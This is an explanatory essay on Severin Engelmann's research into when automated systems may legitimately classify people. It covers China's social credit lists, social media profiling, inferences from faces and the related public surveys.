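# Severin Engelmann on when automated systems may infer traits and classify people

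## When is it legitimate to classify a person?

Severin Engelmann is a technology ethicist who studies automated classification, the use of software to sort people into categories such as "creditworthy" or "trustworthy". Throughout this work, nearly all of it co-authored, Engelmann examines what justifies an automated system in drawing a conclusion about a person and acting on it.

Consumer lenders have long judged applicants by their savings, assets and past defaults. *Understanding the Legitimacy of Digital Socio-Technical Classification Systems* (Engelmann, 2023) describes how some lenders now also use digital footprints, such as an applicant's device type, operating system and email host. Engelmann cites research suggesting that these data can be at least as predictive as a credit bureau's score. Supporters expect their use to give an estimated 2.5 billion people without a financial history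 access to credit.

When lending software turns down an applicant partly because of an old, cheap phone, it has made an *inference*, a conclusion about a person derived from other data. The attribute it infers, creditworthiness, is the *construct*. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so the software uses the phone as a *proxy*, data that stand in for the construct. The model learned which phones go with which outcomes from a *ground truth*, the labels used to train and evaluate it. In lending, those labels can come from repayment records, which are about as reliable as such labels get. For a construct like trustworthiness, they usually come from people's ratings or from questionnaires.

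*Legitimacy* depends on whether anyone can justify the classification, and the lender's authority to make it, to the people it affects, not on whether those people accept it. An applicant may accept a refusal that nobody could defend. Accuracy doesn't establish legitimacy either. Even if owning a cheap phone predicts default, the applicant can ask why the habits of other people with the same phone should decide the loan.

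Engelmann came to these questions from the philosophy of technology and computer science. The Technical University of Munich accepted Engelmann's doctoral thesis in June 2023, and that September Engelmann began a postdoctoral fellowship at Cornell Tech in New York, according to the university's *Severin Engelmann, Ph.D* page. Engelmann later worked with the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum on *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025).

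### Three levels, and no neutral categories

Across the thesis's seven papers, Engelmann asks about legitimacy at three levels. At the level of the whole system, he looks at who builds it, under what incentives and laws, and how they justify having it at all, with China's social credit system as the case. At the level of procedure, he uses the profiling of social media users to examine how good the evidence must be before a system puts someone in a category, how much of it the system needs, and who set the threshold. At the level of the single classification, he asks whether a system may draw one particular conclusion from one kind of data, such as how intelligent someone is from a photograph of their face.

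A classification can be legitimate at one level but not at another. A licensed lender with a decent appeals process might still not be justified in inferring reliability from an email host. This is also why Engelmann finds the usual remedies in AI ethics too narrow. Engineers who "de-bias" a model even out its errors across groups, which does real good, but they can do so without asking whether the data support the inference. Published lists of ethical principles let a company choose whichever reading of "fairness" doesn't interfere with its other goals.

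The framework rests on the claim that no classification of people is value-free, because facts about a person don't fully determine which category they belong in. For example, someone has to decide how late a payment may be before it counts as a default, and whether a borrower who always pays, but always late, is creditworthy. These decisions depend on the beliefs and goals of whoever defines the category, which in practice is whoever has the technology to do the classifying.

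Engelmann's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Its developer judged it fair by one measure of parity between races. Journalists at ProPublica instead counted the people wrongly rated high-risk, and reported in 2016 that this error was about twice as common for people of colour as for white people. Engelmann writes that no decision process can satisfy both definitions of fairness. That is slightly too strong, because they conflict only when the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect. Those conditions nearly always hold, though, so the developer had to choose between the definitions, and data could not settle the choice. Choosing a definition requires a value judgement, but that doesn't make classification arbitrary. Once a lender has defined default as ninety days without payment, whether a borrower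 defaulted is a matter of fact.

The choices behind a category are also hard to see once a system is in use. Engelmann draws here on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, whose book *Sorting Things Out* is a standard study of classification. Designers argue over what a category should mean while they are building a system. Once it is in use, the argument fades, and people who see only the output forget that the category could have been defined differently. The definition also becomes harder to reconsider as more work depends on it. Bowker and Star call this process naturalisation, in which a category loses its "anthropological strangeness" and starts to look like part of the world. Secrecy speeds this up, because outsiders cannot dispute a definition they have never seen. For example, a rejected borrower who learns that their score was low may well come to see the low score as a personal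 trait.

### China's lists of the good and the bad

In 2014 the Chinese government published a plan for a social credit system covering citizens, companies and public bodies. Its most visible parts are public blacklists of people and firms that have broken laws or other norms, and public redlists of those that have complied. People on some blacklists are banned from flights and high-speed trains, and redlisted people may get faster visa processing or free entry to museums.

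Engelmann, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards*, examined whether a citizen could learn from such lists what counts as good and bad. They collected 194,829 records from Beijing's official platform in 2018. That total is the sum of the samples from three lists of bad conduct, and the paper gives no sample size for the redlist. All the blacklist entries they gathered included a reason, often with a reference to the law behind it, but none of the redlist entries did. The Beijing redlist honoured 1,557 "Taxi Stars" and 603 "Five-Star Volunteers". It displayed the hours each volunteer had worked, from 1,500 to 25,400, without stating what had earned the title.

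They suggest several explanations for the contrast. The state can exclude any number of people from trains but has a limited number of first-class tickets to give away, so it may prefer to be vague about how people earn rewards. It may also not want people to treat honesty as a transaction, since research on motivation suggests that payment for a good deed can take away its moral meaning. Or officials may have filled the blacklists with existing legal records, which already cited a law. The study's own data favour this last explanation. Of the company debtors' entries, 95.6% had the same publication date in June 2018, which looks like a bulk transfer from another database.

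A wider survey found a less sharp contrast than the Beijing study. In *Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System*, Engelmann, Chen, Dang and Grossklags (2021) documented 273 blacklists and 154 redlists in the second half of 2019. These covered 30 of China's 31 provincial-level divisions, all but Chongqing, whose server did not respond. They then compared entries on the most common list of each kind. For the blacklist, which covers people and companies that have failed to obey a court order, 24 of the 28 divisions with records gave some explanation for an entry. For redlists, mostly lists of taxpayers in good standing, 16 of 25 did. Divisions therefore gave reasons for punishments more often than for rewards, but most gave reasons for each. The researchers used whatever records they could retrieve, from three blacklist records in Xinjiang to more than 30,000 in Guangxi, so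 the counts describe how platforms display entries and cannot support much finer comparison.

Only 12 of those 28 divisions indicated whether the debtor had since met the obligation, and six gave a date for removing the entry. Eight platforms offered a standard way to contest a record. Some Western media have described a single score for every citizen, but the team found no social credit score on any provincial platform. The number of blacklists also varied widely. Shanxi ran 35, while Inner Mongolia ran one. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* attributes such variety to the absence of a master plan, which let local authorities do largely as they wished. By the end of March 2020, 15 of the 25 divisions that the researchers could still reach already had blacklists for pandemic offences, such as breaking quarantine and selling fake health products.

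China had still not enacted its national social credit law as of January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. The central government's newest project, the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), concerns companies.

The government makes its case for sorting people in this way in short moral tales about ordinary citizens, which the national platform, Credit China, has published since 2017. *Ordinary People as Moral Heroes and Foes* (Chen, Engelmann and Grossklags, 2022) analyses 100 stories of praise and 100 of blame. In the stories of praise, somebody gives up an advantage for the sake of others, as when a poor man repays an old debt or a teacher returns a wallet. In 88 of them, the writer also credits the honest person with other virtues, such as diligence or devotion to parents. Every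 story of blame concerns an unpaid debt and uses the term "Lao Lai", a label for a debtor who refuses to pay. In 59, the writer does nothing to justify the label. The stories generally leave out how the person fell into debt, though illness or a lost job could explain it.

In the terms of the lending case, the unpaid debt is a proxy and dishonesty is the construct. The stories on the national website present the inference from debt to dishonesty as obvious, which is an example of naturalisation. The public was also receptive to them. In a 2017 Ipsos poll that the researchers cite, 47% of Chinese respondents put moral decline among their three greatest concerns, compared with 15% worldwide. The Leiden dissertation *Trust is good, control is better* likewise describes social credit as a response to a perceived moral crisis.

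Engelmann reads the stories as borrowing authority from Confucian ethics, which teaches through the exemplary characters of the gentleman, who understands what is right, and the small man, who understands profit. Engelmann argues that virtues such as honesty and harmony are empty until somebody defines what they require, and that in a one-party state the Party defines them and nobody can challenge it. Engelmann treats this emptiness as a weakness of virtue ethics in particular. That seems doubtful, because fairness was just as open to interpretation in the COMPAS dispute, and the thesis makes much the same criticism of corporate AI principles. The difference is that ProPublica could publish its own definition of fairness and start a public dispute with the developer.

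### Concepts that stay in dispute

Philosophers, following W. B. Gallie's work of the 1950s, call honesty, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness *essentially contested concepts*. People who fully understand such a concept still disagree about its proper meaning, and the disagreement is part of the concept. Stipulating a cut-off for a merely vague term like "tall" does little harm. But a lender that stipulates what "trustworthy" means overrides everyone who holds another view, without giving them a chance to argue for it.

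The thesis ends here because a running system has to compute a single idea of fairness, even though a society can live with several at once. Engelmann therefore describes a classification system as a contested concept in applied form, and sees some use in that, since building on a concept exposes its weak points. Engelmann closes by demanding that anyone who defends a system in the name of fairness or honesty engage with the dispute over what those terms mean, because otherwise the appeal to them justifies nothing.

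This gives builders little guidance. A lender who knows every theory of fairness must still choose one, and Engelmann offers no procedure for choosing. Legitimacy is also on the list of essentially contested concepts, so the framework can hardly establish that a system is legitimate, though it can still provide grounds for objecting to one. On nearly any reading of legitimacy, a category is hard to defend if the people it covers can neither see its definition nor dispute it.

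### Acceptance or legitimacy?

A state can get people to accept a system without making it legitimate, so it is fair to ask which of the two the social credit studies measure. Engelmann's thesis describes their core contribution as showing how an authoritarian system "successfully legitimates" nationwide classification. To legitimate a system in this sense is to get people to believe in it. Sociologists since Max Weber have studied this kind of belief regardless of whether the system deserves it.

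Yet none of the three studies measures belief. Two record what the platforms displayed, and the study of the stories records how the government argues, without data from readers. The nearest evidence for "successfully" is a separate online survey of about 2,200 Chinese citizens by the political scientist Genia Kostka, in which roughly 80% viewed social credit favourably. Engelmann, Chen and colleagues report that figure but doubt it, because people who live under internet surveillance may not answer such a survey freely.

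The studies partly answer whether the classification is legitimate in the stricter sense. To judge whether a blacklist entry is justified, the person listed needs to know the reason for it, how it will end and where to dispute it. The study of the 30 divisions looked at all three. A system that leaves out this information has a defect that public approval cannot fix. Supplying it is still not enough, since an entry can cite a law correctly and carry a disproportionate penalty. In five of the blame stories, the punishment reaches the debtor's family, for example by keeping a child out of a private school. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* also warned that "credit" could become an arbitrary term with disproportionate punishments attached.

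Nobody in these studies asked the people on the lists what justification they would accept. Engelmann and colleagues did ask the public similar questions about social media profiles and faces.

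## Profiles and a person's say over who they are

Unlike a Chinese blacklist, which carries visible penalties, a social media profile mostly determines which posts and adverts a user sees. Critics have therefore usually looked for harm in the profile's effects, such as discriminatory advertising or political polarisation. In *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts*, Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues (2022) argue that the way a platform makes the profile can itself be wrong. In the thesis, Engelmann calls such problems "independent of the consequences" of classification.

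Their argument has three premises. People can justify and control essential parts of their self-concept, their understanding of who they are. A platform builds its own account of a person by deciding what their clicks, posts, contacts and locations mean. The platform gives the person no usable way to examine the reasons for this account or change the account. It therefore takes over the person's task of defining who they are, even if its account is accurate.

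Engelmann and colleagues call the platform's account of a person a *formalistic self-concept*. They object to the platform alone deciding what the data mean. They don't claim that the profile is the person's identity or equivalent to it.

### Justification and control

The claim about what people can do rests on the work of three philosophers of personal identity. Harry Frankfurt held that people have desires about their desires. Someone who feels like eating a steak can also want to be a person who doesn't eat meat, and Frankfurt thought this ability makes someone a person. Charles Taylor distinguished a weak evaluator, who picks whatever is most satisfying, from a strong evaluator, who asks what kind of desire is worth having. People need a vocabulary for that question, and they learn it from others. Marya Schechtman argued that people create their identities by organising their experiences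 into a life story that others can follow. The meaning of each moment depends on its place in that story, so no single moment defines a person.

Frankfurt holds that individuals form their self-concepts almost entirely by themselves, while Taylor and Schechtman hold that other people also play a part. Engelmann and colleagues, who consider only Western theories, adopt the view all three share, that people can give reasons for their self-concepts and have some power to shape them.

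This describes an ability, and having an ability doesn't give anyone a claim on a company's database. A platform that classifies someone as a football fan doesn't stop them from deciding that football is not part of who they are. The argument needs a further premise, that people are owed a say in the accounts that powerful organisations keep of them. Without it, the only thing wrong with a bad profile is that it is inaccurate. Engelmann and colleagues draw this premise from the right to informational self-determination, which many privacy laws recognise, and trace that right to the value of developing freely as a person.

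### Reading for a friend

Suppose a user's friend falls ill with multiple sclerosis, and the user spends a week reading about the disease but never tells the platform anything about it. Engelmann and colleagues would call the reading an implicit identity claim, something a person reveals without meaning to. The platform logs the articles, its software converts them into a score, and once the score is high enough, the platform classifies the user as interested in multiple sclerosis. Advertisers can then target users with that interest.

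The platform made every decision in that process. It decided that reading counts as interest, that a dozen articles were enough when two would not have been, that the reason for reading didn't matter, and how long the reading would count. Interests change over time, which engineers call concept drift. They often handle it with a sliding window, retraining the model on recent data and dropping older data. With a one-month window, the illness soon disappears from the profile, though the friend may still be ill, while a one-year window keeps it there long after the user has stopped reading about it. In Schechtman's terms, the platform has data from part of the user's life but lacks the narrative that explains it.

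A platform can also judge the user by what other people do. Collaborative filtering software finds users with similar past behaviour and assumes that they will like similar things. If most readers of those articles went on to click on adverts for treatments, this user will get the adverts too. Engelmann and colleagues object that the method decides what is desirable for one person from what others desired. Strictly, it only predicts what the user will click. There is still a related problem, because clicks can show what someone wanted at the time but show little about whether they were glad to want it.

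The label may be accurate, since the user was interested in the illness. But the user has no chance to explain why they were interested, so making the model more accurate would not resolve the objection.

Chatbot companies now make similar decisions about what to keep. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users who donated their chat histories. Only 4% were stored at the user's explicit request. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests phrased differently, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless asked, yet 35% of participants had health information in memory. Of all the memories, 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said.

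*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes storing what a user said from inferring something new. In a pilot on such inferences in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 started with three facts about an invented user and built profiles of more than 120 inferred attributes after eight rounds of simulated conversation. The pilot used only two invented users and instructed the models to retain earlier attributes, so the totals are weak evidence about ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative. The models that accumulated attributes fastest dropped at most 5% of them from one round to the next, while two smaller models dropped 70% or more, so how long a guess about someone lasts depends heavily on which model a company uses.

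### Two trade-offs

Making a user's profile more faithful reduces their privacy. A platform needs a constant supply of data about someone to keep up with their changing interests. It might have to read a user's messages to learn that they were reading something for a friend's sake. Collaborative filtering needs less new data about the user, but only because it relies on what other people did.

Showing users their profiles lets them dispute the labels, but it creates a different risk, because they may come to believe those labels. Engelmann and colleagues think this is more likely when the same label keeps appearing, or when users take the software's output for an objective reading of their wishes. Some users might even welcome not having to interpret their own lives. Transparency meant to give people more control would then give the platform more influence over how they see themselves.

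A user who changes their mind after seeing a profile hasn't necessarily lost autonomy. Taylor and Schechtman hold that people always come to understand themselves partly through others. Someone who finds "gambling" among their interests and resolves to stop has done the kind of reflecting that Frankfurt had in mind. In *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025), for example, 14 people looked at interests that software had inferred from their YouTube histories, and 12 reported that it helped them consider whether their viewing matched their goals. The danger therefore lies in adopting a label without thinking about it, which is a narrower problem than the trade-off suggests.

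### What 368 users thought

Engelmann and colleagues surveyed 368 social media users about these trade-offs, recruiting them in the United States through the research platform Prolific in July and August 2021. About 69% were between 18 and 35. Every participant read the same short description of an imaginary platform resembling Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. The platform draws conclusions about its users' interests, politics, religion and personality, and stores them in a "user data profile". Participants then rated a series of statements on a seven-point scale.

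| Statement (paraphrased) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Algorithms can accurately infer my interests | 89.9% |
| Algorithms can accurately infer my political stance | 80.5% |
| The platform could tell whether I had changed as a person | 68.9% |
| My whole profile tells an accurate story of my life since I joined | 37.9% |
| The platform should take care that my profile is accurate | 72.4% |
| It should collect as much of my data as possible to get it right | 17.9% |
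| I want to know what the platform has concluded about me | 90.1% |
| The platform should let me correct errors | 90.2% |
| I am motivated to correct wrong conclusions | 60.2% |
| I would compare my profile with the person I think I am | 84.1% |
| Seeing my profile would make me re-evaluate who I am | 21.5% |

Respondents thought a platform could get many facts about them right without capturing their story, a view close to Schechtman's. Only 35.5% believed it could distinguish who they are in private from who they are with others online.

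Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people prefer privacy to accuracy. Respondents might have rejected the statement about collecting "as much of my data as possible" because it is extreme, but only 28.8% agreed even that the platform should collect their data to create the profile. Many apparently didn't want the profile at all, but wanted it to be accurate if there had to be one.

They were less eager to maintain it. Correcting and maintaining a profile would be too tedious for 37.8%, though 45.4% disagreed. Engelmann and colleagues note that platforms work hard to give advertisers usable controls for choosing audiences, so the platforms could presumably build some for users too. Limited interest in making corrections is also a poor reason to withhold the option, since people can value a right they seldom use.

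### Would seeing a profile change anyone?

Only 11.5% of respondents thought a profile would make them reconsider their politics, and 9.2% their religion. If they are right, there is little reason to worry that transparency will change how people see themselves. Engelmann finds it hard to believe that people would be so unaffected, especially if they see the same labels repeatedly. Respondents' answers were also inconsistent, since 36.6% agreed that interests in their profile that they hadn't known about would likely become new interests of theirs.

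The survey participants predicted how they would react to a profile of themselves without seeing one, and such predictions can be wrong. Several experiments have measured people's actual reactions.

Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, ran four studies of adverts that participants knew had been targeted at them because of their online behaviour. Participants adjusted their view of themselves to fit what the advert implied about them. In one experiment, described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, those who saw such an advert for a green product were more likely than other participants to give to an environmental cause. The effect appeared only when the implied label plausibly matched the person's past behaviour. This connects the two trade-offs, because a more accurate profile takes more data and is also more likely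 to change how its subject sees themselves.

In *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, Petro (2020) tested 120 people and found some support for the idea that unfavourable personalised adverts also temporarily change how people see themselves, though the groups were small because the study had five conditions. Petro also describes earlier interviews in which people saw incorrect interests that an advertising system had assigned to them. Many looked for something they had done that might justify the mistake, whereas the user who read about multiple sclerosis knows the real reason.

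Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, measured behaviour in an experiment with 566 people. An investor entrusted each participant with 10 units of money, the experimenters tripled it, and the participant decided how much of the 30 units to repay. Without any prediction, participants repaid 12.15 units on average. If an algorithm had predicted that they would repay more than 10, and the investor knew it, they repaid 13.45. If it had predicted 10 or less and the investor had invested anyway, they repaid 9.13. Participants chose an amount for each possible prediction before learning their own, so the predictions affected how much they repaid whether or not the predictions were correct. Bauer and Gill attribute the shift mainly to what participants thought the investor expected. Such a change in behaviour need not involve any change in self-concept.

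Together, the experiments suggest that people are not immune to labels, at least in the short run. Bauer and Gill's participants finished in about ten minutes, and Petro looked only for a temporary effect. It is still unknown whether a label can become a lasting part of someone's life story.

### Friends, employers and platforms

Friends and employers also draw conclusions about people, often from thin evidence and without asking. If that alone were wrong, almost everyone would be at fault. But when a friend misjudges someone, that person will usually say so and can argue with the friend. Schechtman thinks a person's story takes shape through this kind of exchange, as their own account meets other people's. People can't have this exchange with a platform that hides its conclusions.

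An employer who keeps a private file on an employee and never discusses it also gives the employee no say in how they are classified. The objection therefore applies to anyone who classifies people without hearing them, with or without software. Platforms stand out mainly for their scale, since one company's rules can determine how a click is interpreted for billions of users. The objection is weak for a trivial label that nobody uses, and much stronger for a label about someone's illness or religion.

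Platforms now give users some control over their profiles. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a tool that shows users the topics behind their recommendations and lets them add topics or ask for less of them. By June 2026 it covered the main feed, Reels and Explore. Before the 2021 survey, Google and Facebook already had pages where users could view their advertising interests. The thesis's statement that platforms offer no means of justification or control was therefore too strong, though the paper's complaint that they offer no *usable* means is easier to defend. Users also try to influence their profiles through what they watch. The 24 TikTok users whom Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed recognised parts of their identity in the feed and wanted it to match how they saw themselves.

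These tools offer users more control than justification. On Instagram, the user in the example could ask for fewer posts about multiple sclerosis, but would not learn how many articles led to the label. The announcement also concerns recommendations and doesn't mention advertising, the subject of the 2022 paper.

People may also give a machine's description more weight than a person's. Across three studies, *Algorithm‐Generated Identity Labeling Promotes Identity‐Consistent Product Preferences* (2025) found that consumers identified more strongly with labels from an algorithm than from humans, partly because they expected the algorithm to be more accurate. Bauer and Gill found a difference only when the investor had gone against the prediction. Participants then moved towards the prediction if it came from an algorithm but not if it came from human experts. If people trust algorithms more,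 they will find it harder to dismiss a platform's mistake about them than a friend's.

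## What makes an inference about a person reasonable

If people find it hard to dismiss what a company concludes about them, the law could at least require the company to defend the conclusion. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a legal right to this defence in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that European data protection law gives people some control over the data companies collect about them, but very little over what companies conclude from it. The European Court of Justice has mostly limited the law to the data used in an evaluation. Anyone who wants to challenge the evaluation itself has to use another law that covers their case, such as one against discrimination.

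### What a company would have to show

The proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, and those that are hard to verify and used in important decisions. A lender that judges creditworthiness from the way applicants click through a website would be making one. Before using the method at scale, it would have to explain why clicks are an acceptable basis for judging borrowers, given the intrusion on their privacy, and why the inference is relevant to the loan. It would also have to show that its data are accurate and its method statistically reliable. If it knew that some clicking habits were a proxy for a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, it would have to tell applicants.

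Only the requirement of reliability is a technical matter, and accurate predictions alone would not satisfy the other two.

People could also contest an inference after the company has made it. Someone wrongly classified as a tenant can prove that they own their home, but nobody can disprove a prediction that they will default within five years. Wachter and Mittelstadt would therefore let people dispute the data and the method or supply further information. The company could still reject the challenge, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want to leave it free to make its own decisions. How much this right protects people therefore depends on the justification the company must give in advance, and on who checks it. They say that companies should not judge alone whether an inference justifies the loss of privacy, but they don't settle who else should.

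The proposal has a precedent in a German law that, from 2010, required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and forbade them from scoring people based on their address alone. That law is no longer in force.

### Two portraits

In *Setting the Stage* (2019), a paper included in the thesis, Engelmann and Jens Grossklags cite the call for a "Right to Reasonable Inferences" and look for a standard of reasonableness that would suit software that interprets pictures of people. They adopt what they call an empiricist view, in which a belief is reasonable if it is proportional to the evidence for it, regardless of what anyone wants to do with the belief.

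They applied this standard to two portraits, which they uploaded to a public demonstration of image recognition software by the company Clarifai. The software labelled the portrait of a woman with words including "woman", "indoors", "pretty" and "intelligence", and the portrait of a man with words including "man", "smile", "fine-looking" and "crazy".

The man was not smiling, so "smile" was incorrect. Engelmann and Grossklags still count it as a reasonable inference, because a photograph of a face is the right kind of evidence for a smile and the software misread it. They consider "crazy" unreasonable whether or not it is correct, because a portrait is the wrong kind of evidence for someone's state of mind. A model can score well on such a label, but only by matching the labels of people who made the same mistake when they labelled its training data.

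To tell the two kinds of error apart, they ask whether more evidence of the same type could change the conclusion. A second photograph of the same scene might show that the woman was outdoors after all. But they hold that no number of more portraits would make it more or less likely that she is intelligent. They reject "pretty" on similar grounds, because it expresses a judgement of taste that no photograph could refute.

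The woman's portrait came from a website that generates pictures of people who do not exist, so the software attributed intelligence to a nonexistent person. Engelmann and Grossklags credit the site but do not discuss this point, though it supports their argument.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because its result for inferring intelligence from portraits depends on whether faces carry any information about intelligence, which is an empirical question. If intelligent people differed slightly in appearance, more portraits of someone could improve a guess about their intelligence. The paper also treats "woman" and "man" as inferences that "cannot be argued against", but participants in the later surveys did argue against them, because some people's gender doesn't match what others see in their face.

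### The charge of physiognomy

Critics of *facial analysis AI*, software that infers attributes from a face rather than identifying the person, often compare it to physiognomy, the practice of reading character from appearance. Johann Caspar Lavater, Cesare Lombroso and Francis Galton developed physiognomy into elaborate classifications of faces. Some critics want lawmakers to ban "physiognomic AI".

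The comparison alone doesn't show that the software is wrong, since a method can resemble a discredited theory and still work. The stronger objection comes from psychology. People form first impressions of a face almost automatically, and these impressions influence hiring, elections and prison sentences. Yet most of the research reviewed in *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022) finds them largely inaccurate, with at most a "kernel of truth". Developers of facial analysis tend to cite a smaller body of work that finds them somewhat accurate.

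In the thesis, Engelmann also objects that many papers compare numerous facial features with numerous traits and report the significant correlations without correcting for the number of comparisons. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in twenty will look significant even if no feature is related to any trait. Engelmann rejects the defence that software only does what people do when they meet a stranger, because people are often wrong about strangers, so their habits are a poor standard for a machine.

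### What people accept

Engelmann and colleagues surveyed 3,745 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find out what the public considers acceptable. They chose the platform partly because its workers have labelled some of the most important image datasets. Half the participants read about a company that analyses social media users' portraits to choose product adverts for them, and the other half read about one that analyses applicants' photographs to help decide whom to hire.

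Each participant rated eight inferences on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 7 (strong disagreement). Four concerned visible features: gender, skin colour, glasses and emotional expression. The others concerned intelligence, trustworthiness, assertiveness and likability. The researchers asked whether each inference was reasonable, fair, justifiable, acceptable, responsible or appropriate, using one of these words per participant, and gave half the participants a dictionary definition of the word. With two settings, six words, and a definition either given or not, there were 24 groups.

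Participants rejected the four character traits in both settings. Likability, for example, averaged 5.04 for advertising and 5.16 for hiring. The setting mattered much more for visible features. Participants clearly accepted inferences about skin colour for advertising, with an average of 2.88, but the average for hiring was 4.19. Engelmann and colleagues report that participants rejected both gender and skin colour in hiring, but "divided" would be more accurate for skin colour, because 4.19 is barely past the neutral point of 4.

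Neither the choice of word nor the definition made a significant difference. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people have a robust idea of which inferences are right. But participants may have read all six words as asking whether they approved of the inferences. In that case, the ratings can't show what people specifically mean by "reasonable", and their written reasons are more useful.

There were 29,760 of these. Researchers read a sample, agreed on seven categories and labelled examples. They used the labelled examples to train the language model RoBERTa to sort the rest, and it matched the human labels in 95% of test cases. Most reasons were either *evidentialist*, about whether a face is sufficient evidence for the inference, or *pragmatist*, about whether making the inference has good or bad results, including whether it helps with the decision. The table shows how often participants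 gave the main reasons.

| Inference and setting | Agreed: AI can tell | Agreed: relevant | Disagreed: AI cannot tell | Disagreed: not relevant | Disagreed: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible features, advertising | 62.6% | 23.1% | 25.0% | 26.4% | 25.7% |
| Visible features, hiring | 68.1% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 50.7% | 21.1% |
| Character traits, advertising | 40.2% | 30.6% | 72.1% | 10.1% | 6.5% |
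| Character traits, hiring | 22.1% | 54.8% | 75.4% | 7.2% | 5.6% |

People who objected to inferring character mostly said that a face doesn't show it, while those who objected to using visible features in hiring mostly said that the features were irrelevant to the job. Only 5% of the objections to inferring skin colour in hiring were that AI couldn't infer it.

Engelmann and colleagues describe participants as either evidentialists or pragmatists, but these labels describe reasons better than people, because the same person could say both that a face doesn't show intelligence and that skin colour is irrelevant to a job.

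### Experts and other countries

In *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI*, Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2022) found no significant difference between how people with knowledge of AI and laypeople rated any of the eight inferences. They compared 122 people who had shown their knowledge of AI in a test, mostly graduate students in Europe, with 122 American laypeople from the earlier survey, and checked the results against 102 European undergraduates. With only about 60 people per group in each setting, the study could have missed modest differences.

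The groups' reasons did differ. Laypeople more often said that a portrait was insufficient evidence or that an inference was irrelevant, while AI-competent participants more often raised discrimination and other ethical concerns. Some pointed out that a model trained on people's impressions learns who *looks* trustworthy. Engelmann worries that companies will then treat the apparent trait as real.

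In *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI*, Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2024) extended the survey to 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States, with samples that reflected each country's demographics. Japanese participants were the most critical and Kenyans the most favourable. Views on whether AI should infer beauty or skin colour differed sharply between countries. In all four, participants were more negative about its use in hiring than in advertising, and they tended to oppose inferring intelligence and trustworthiness.

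Ullstein and colleagues conclude that no facial classification is simply "common sense", which counters developers' defense that their categories are intuitive. Still, the shared opposition to inferring intelligence and trustworthiness is substantial common ground, and it makes the earlier result harder to dismiss as peculiar to American Mechanical Turk workers.

### The legitimacy pitfall

More than half of the participants who approved of inferring character traits in hiring did so because the traits matter at work. An employer may well need likable staff, but that isn't evidence that likability can be inferred from a photograph. Engelmann calls this reasoning a "legitimacy pitfall" because it lets a company defend an unsupported inference by citing the good it would do if it were true.

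In the 2022 study, Engelmann and colleagues argue that the setting does not affect how well the evidence supports an inference, and so should not change whether the inference is acceptable.

A pragmatist can reply that people often have good reason to act on weak evidence. Suppose a clinic uses software that looks for signs of depression in patients' faces, and a doctor then talks to everyone it flags. Most of them may be well and not need the conversation, but the clinic might still find a few people who would otherwise have gone without help. If an employer used the same software to reject applicants, each mistake could keep someone from getting a job. The same evidence is therefore good enough for the clinic but not for the employer.

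The reply shows that the setting affects how much evidence is enough, but some evidence is still needed. If the flagged patients were no more likely to be depressed than anyone else, the clinic could do just as well by choosing patients at random. The clinic also doesn't have to conclude that a flagged patient is depressed, only that a conversation is worthwhile.

Skin colour poses the opposite problem for a purely evidentialist view. A good photograph usually shows it, yet an employer who records it to choose between applicants does something wrong. Since the evidence is sufficient, the objection must be to how the employer uses the inference. A reasonable inference about a person therefore requires sufficient evidence, but a company must also justify making it. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal likewise requires inferences to be both reliable and acceptable.

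Engelmann moves towards this position at the end of the thesis, saying that classification systems need both epistemic and pragmatic support. Engelmann also considers a less strict evidentialism, partly to protect privacy, since strict evidentialism would require companies to consider all the available evidence about a person. The thesis leaves open how much evidence would be enough and whether that should depend only on the stakes.

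### Why ask the public?

A survey can't show which inferences are justified, since people may accept an inference that isn't legitimate. Wachter and Mittelstadt make a similar point about the law, where regulators sometimes judge fairness by what users reasonably expect.

Engelmann and colleagues present public input as a complement to ethical analysis, and don't claim that a majority settles the matter. They give two main arguments for public input. First, the ethical principles that expert groups write are vague. Second, the companies that commission image datasets decide how software will interpret faces, with little pressure to explain their decisions, and on democratic grounds the people whose faces are interpreted should have at least some say. The researchers also expect norms to change, and repeated surveys could track the change.

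These arguments work better for some questions than for others. Most participants who accepted the inference of emotional expression believed that AI can recognize it from a face. Emotion researchers now dispute how reliably expressions indicate feelings, and survey responses can't resolve that dispute. But whether an employer should consider an applicant's expression at all depends partly on how people are willing to be treated, which their answers help to show.

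### What the AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act, in the April 2024 text that Ullstein and colleagues describe, bans the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The exception allows for the pragmatist's medical case. The Act classifies other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which imposes legal duties but does not ban them.

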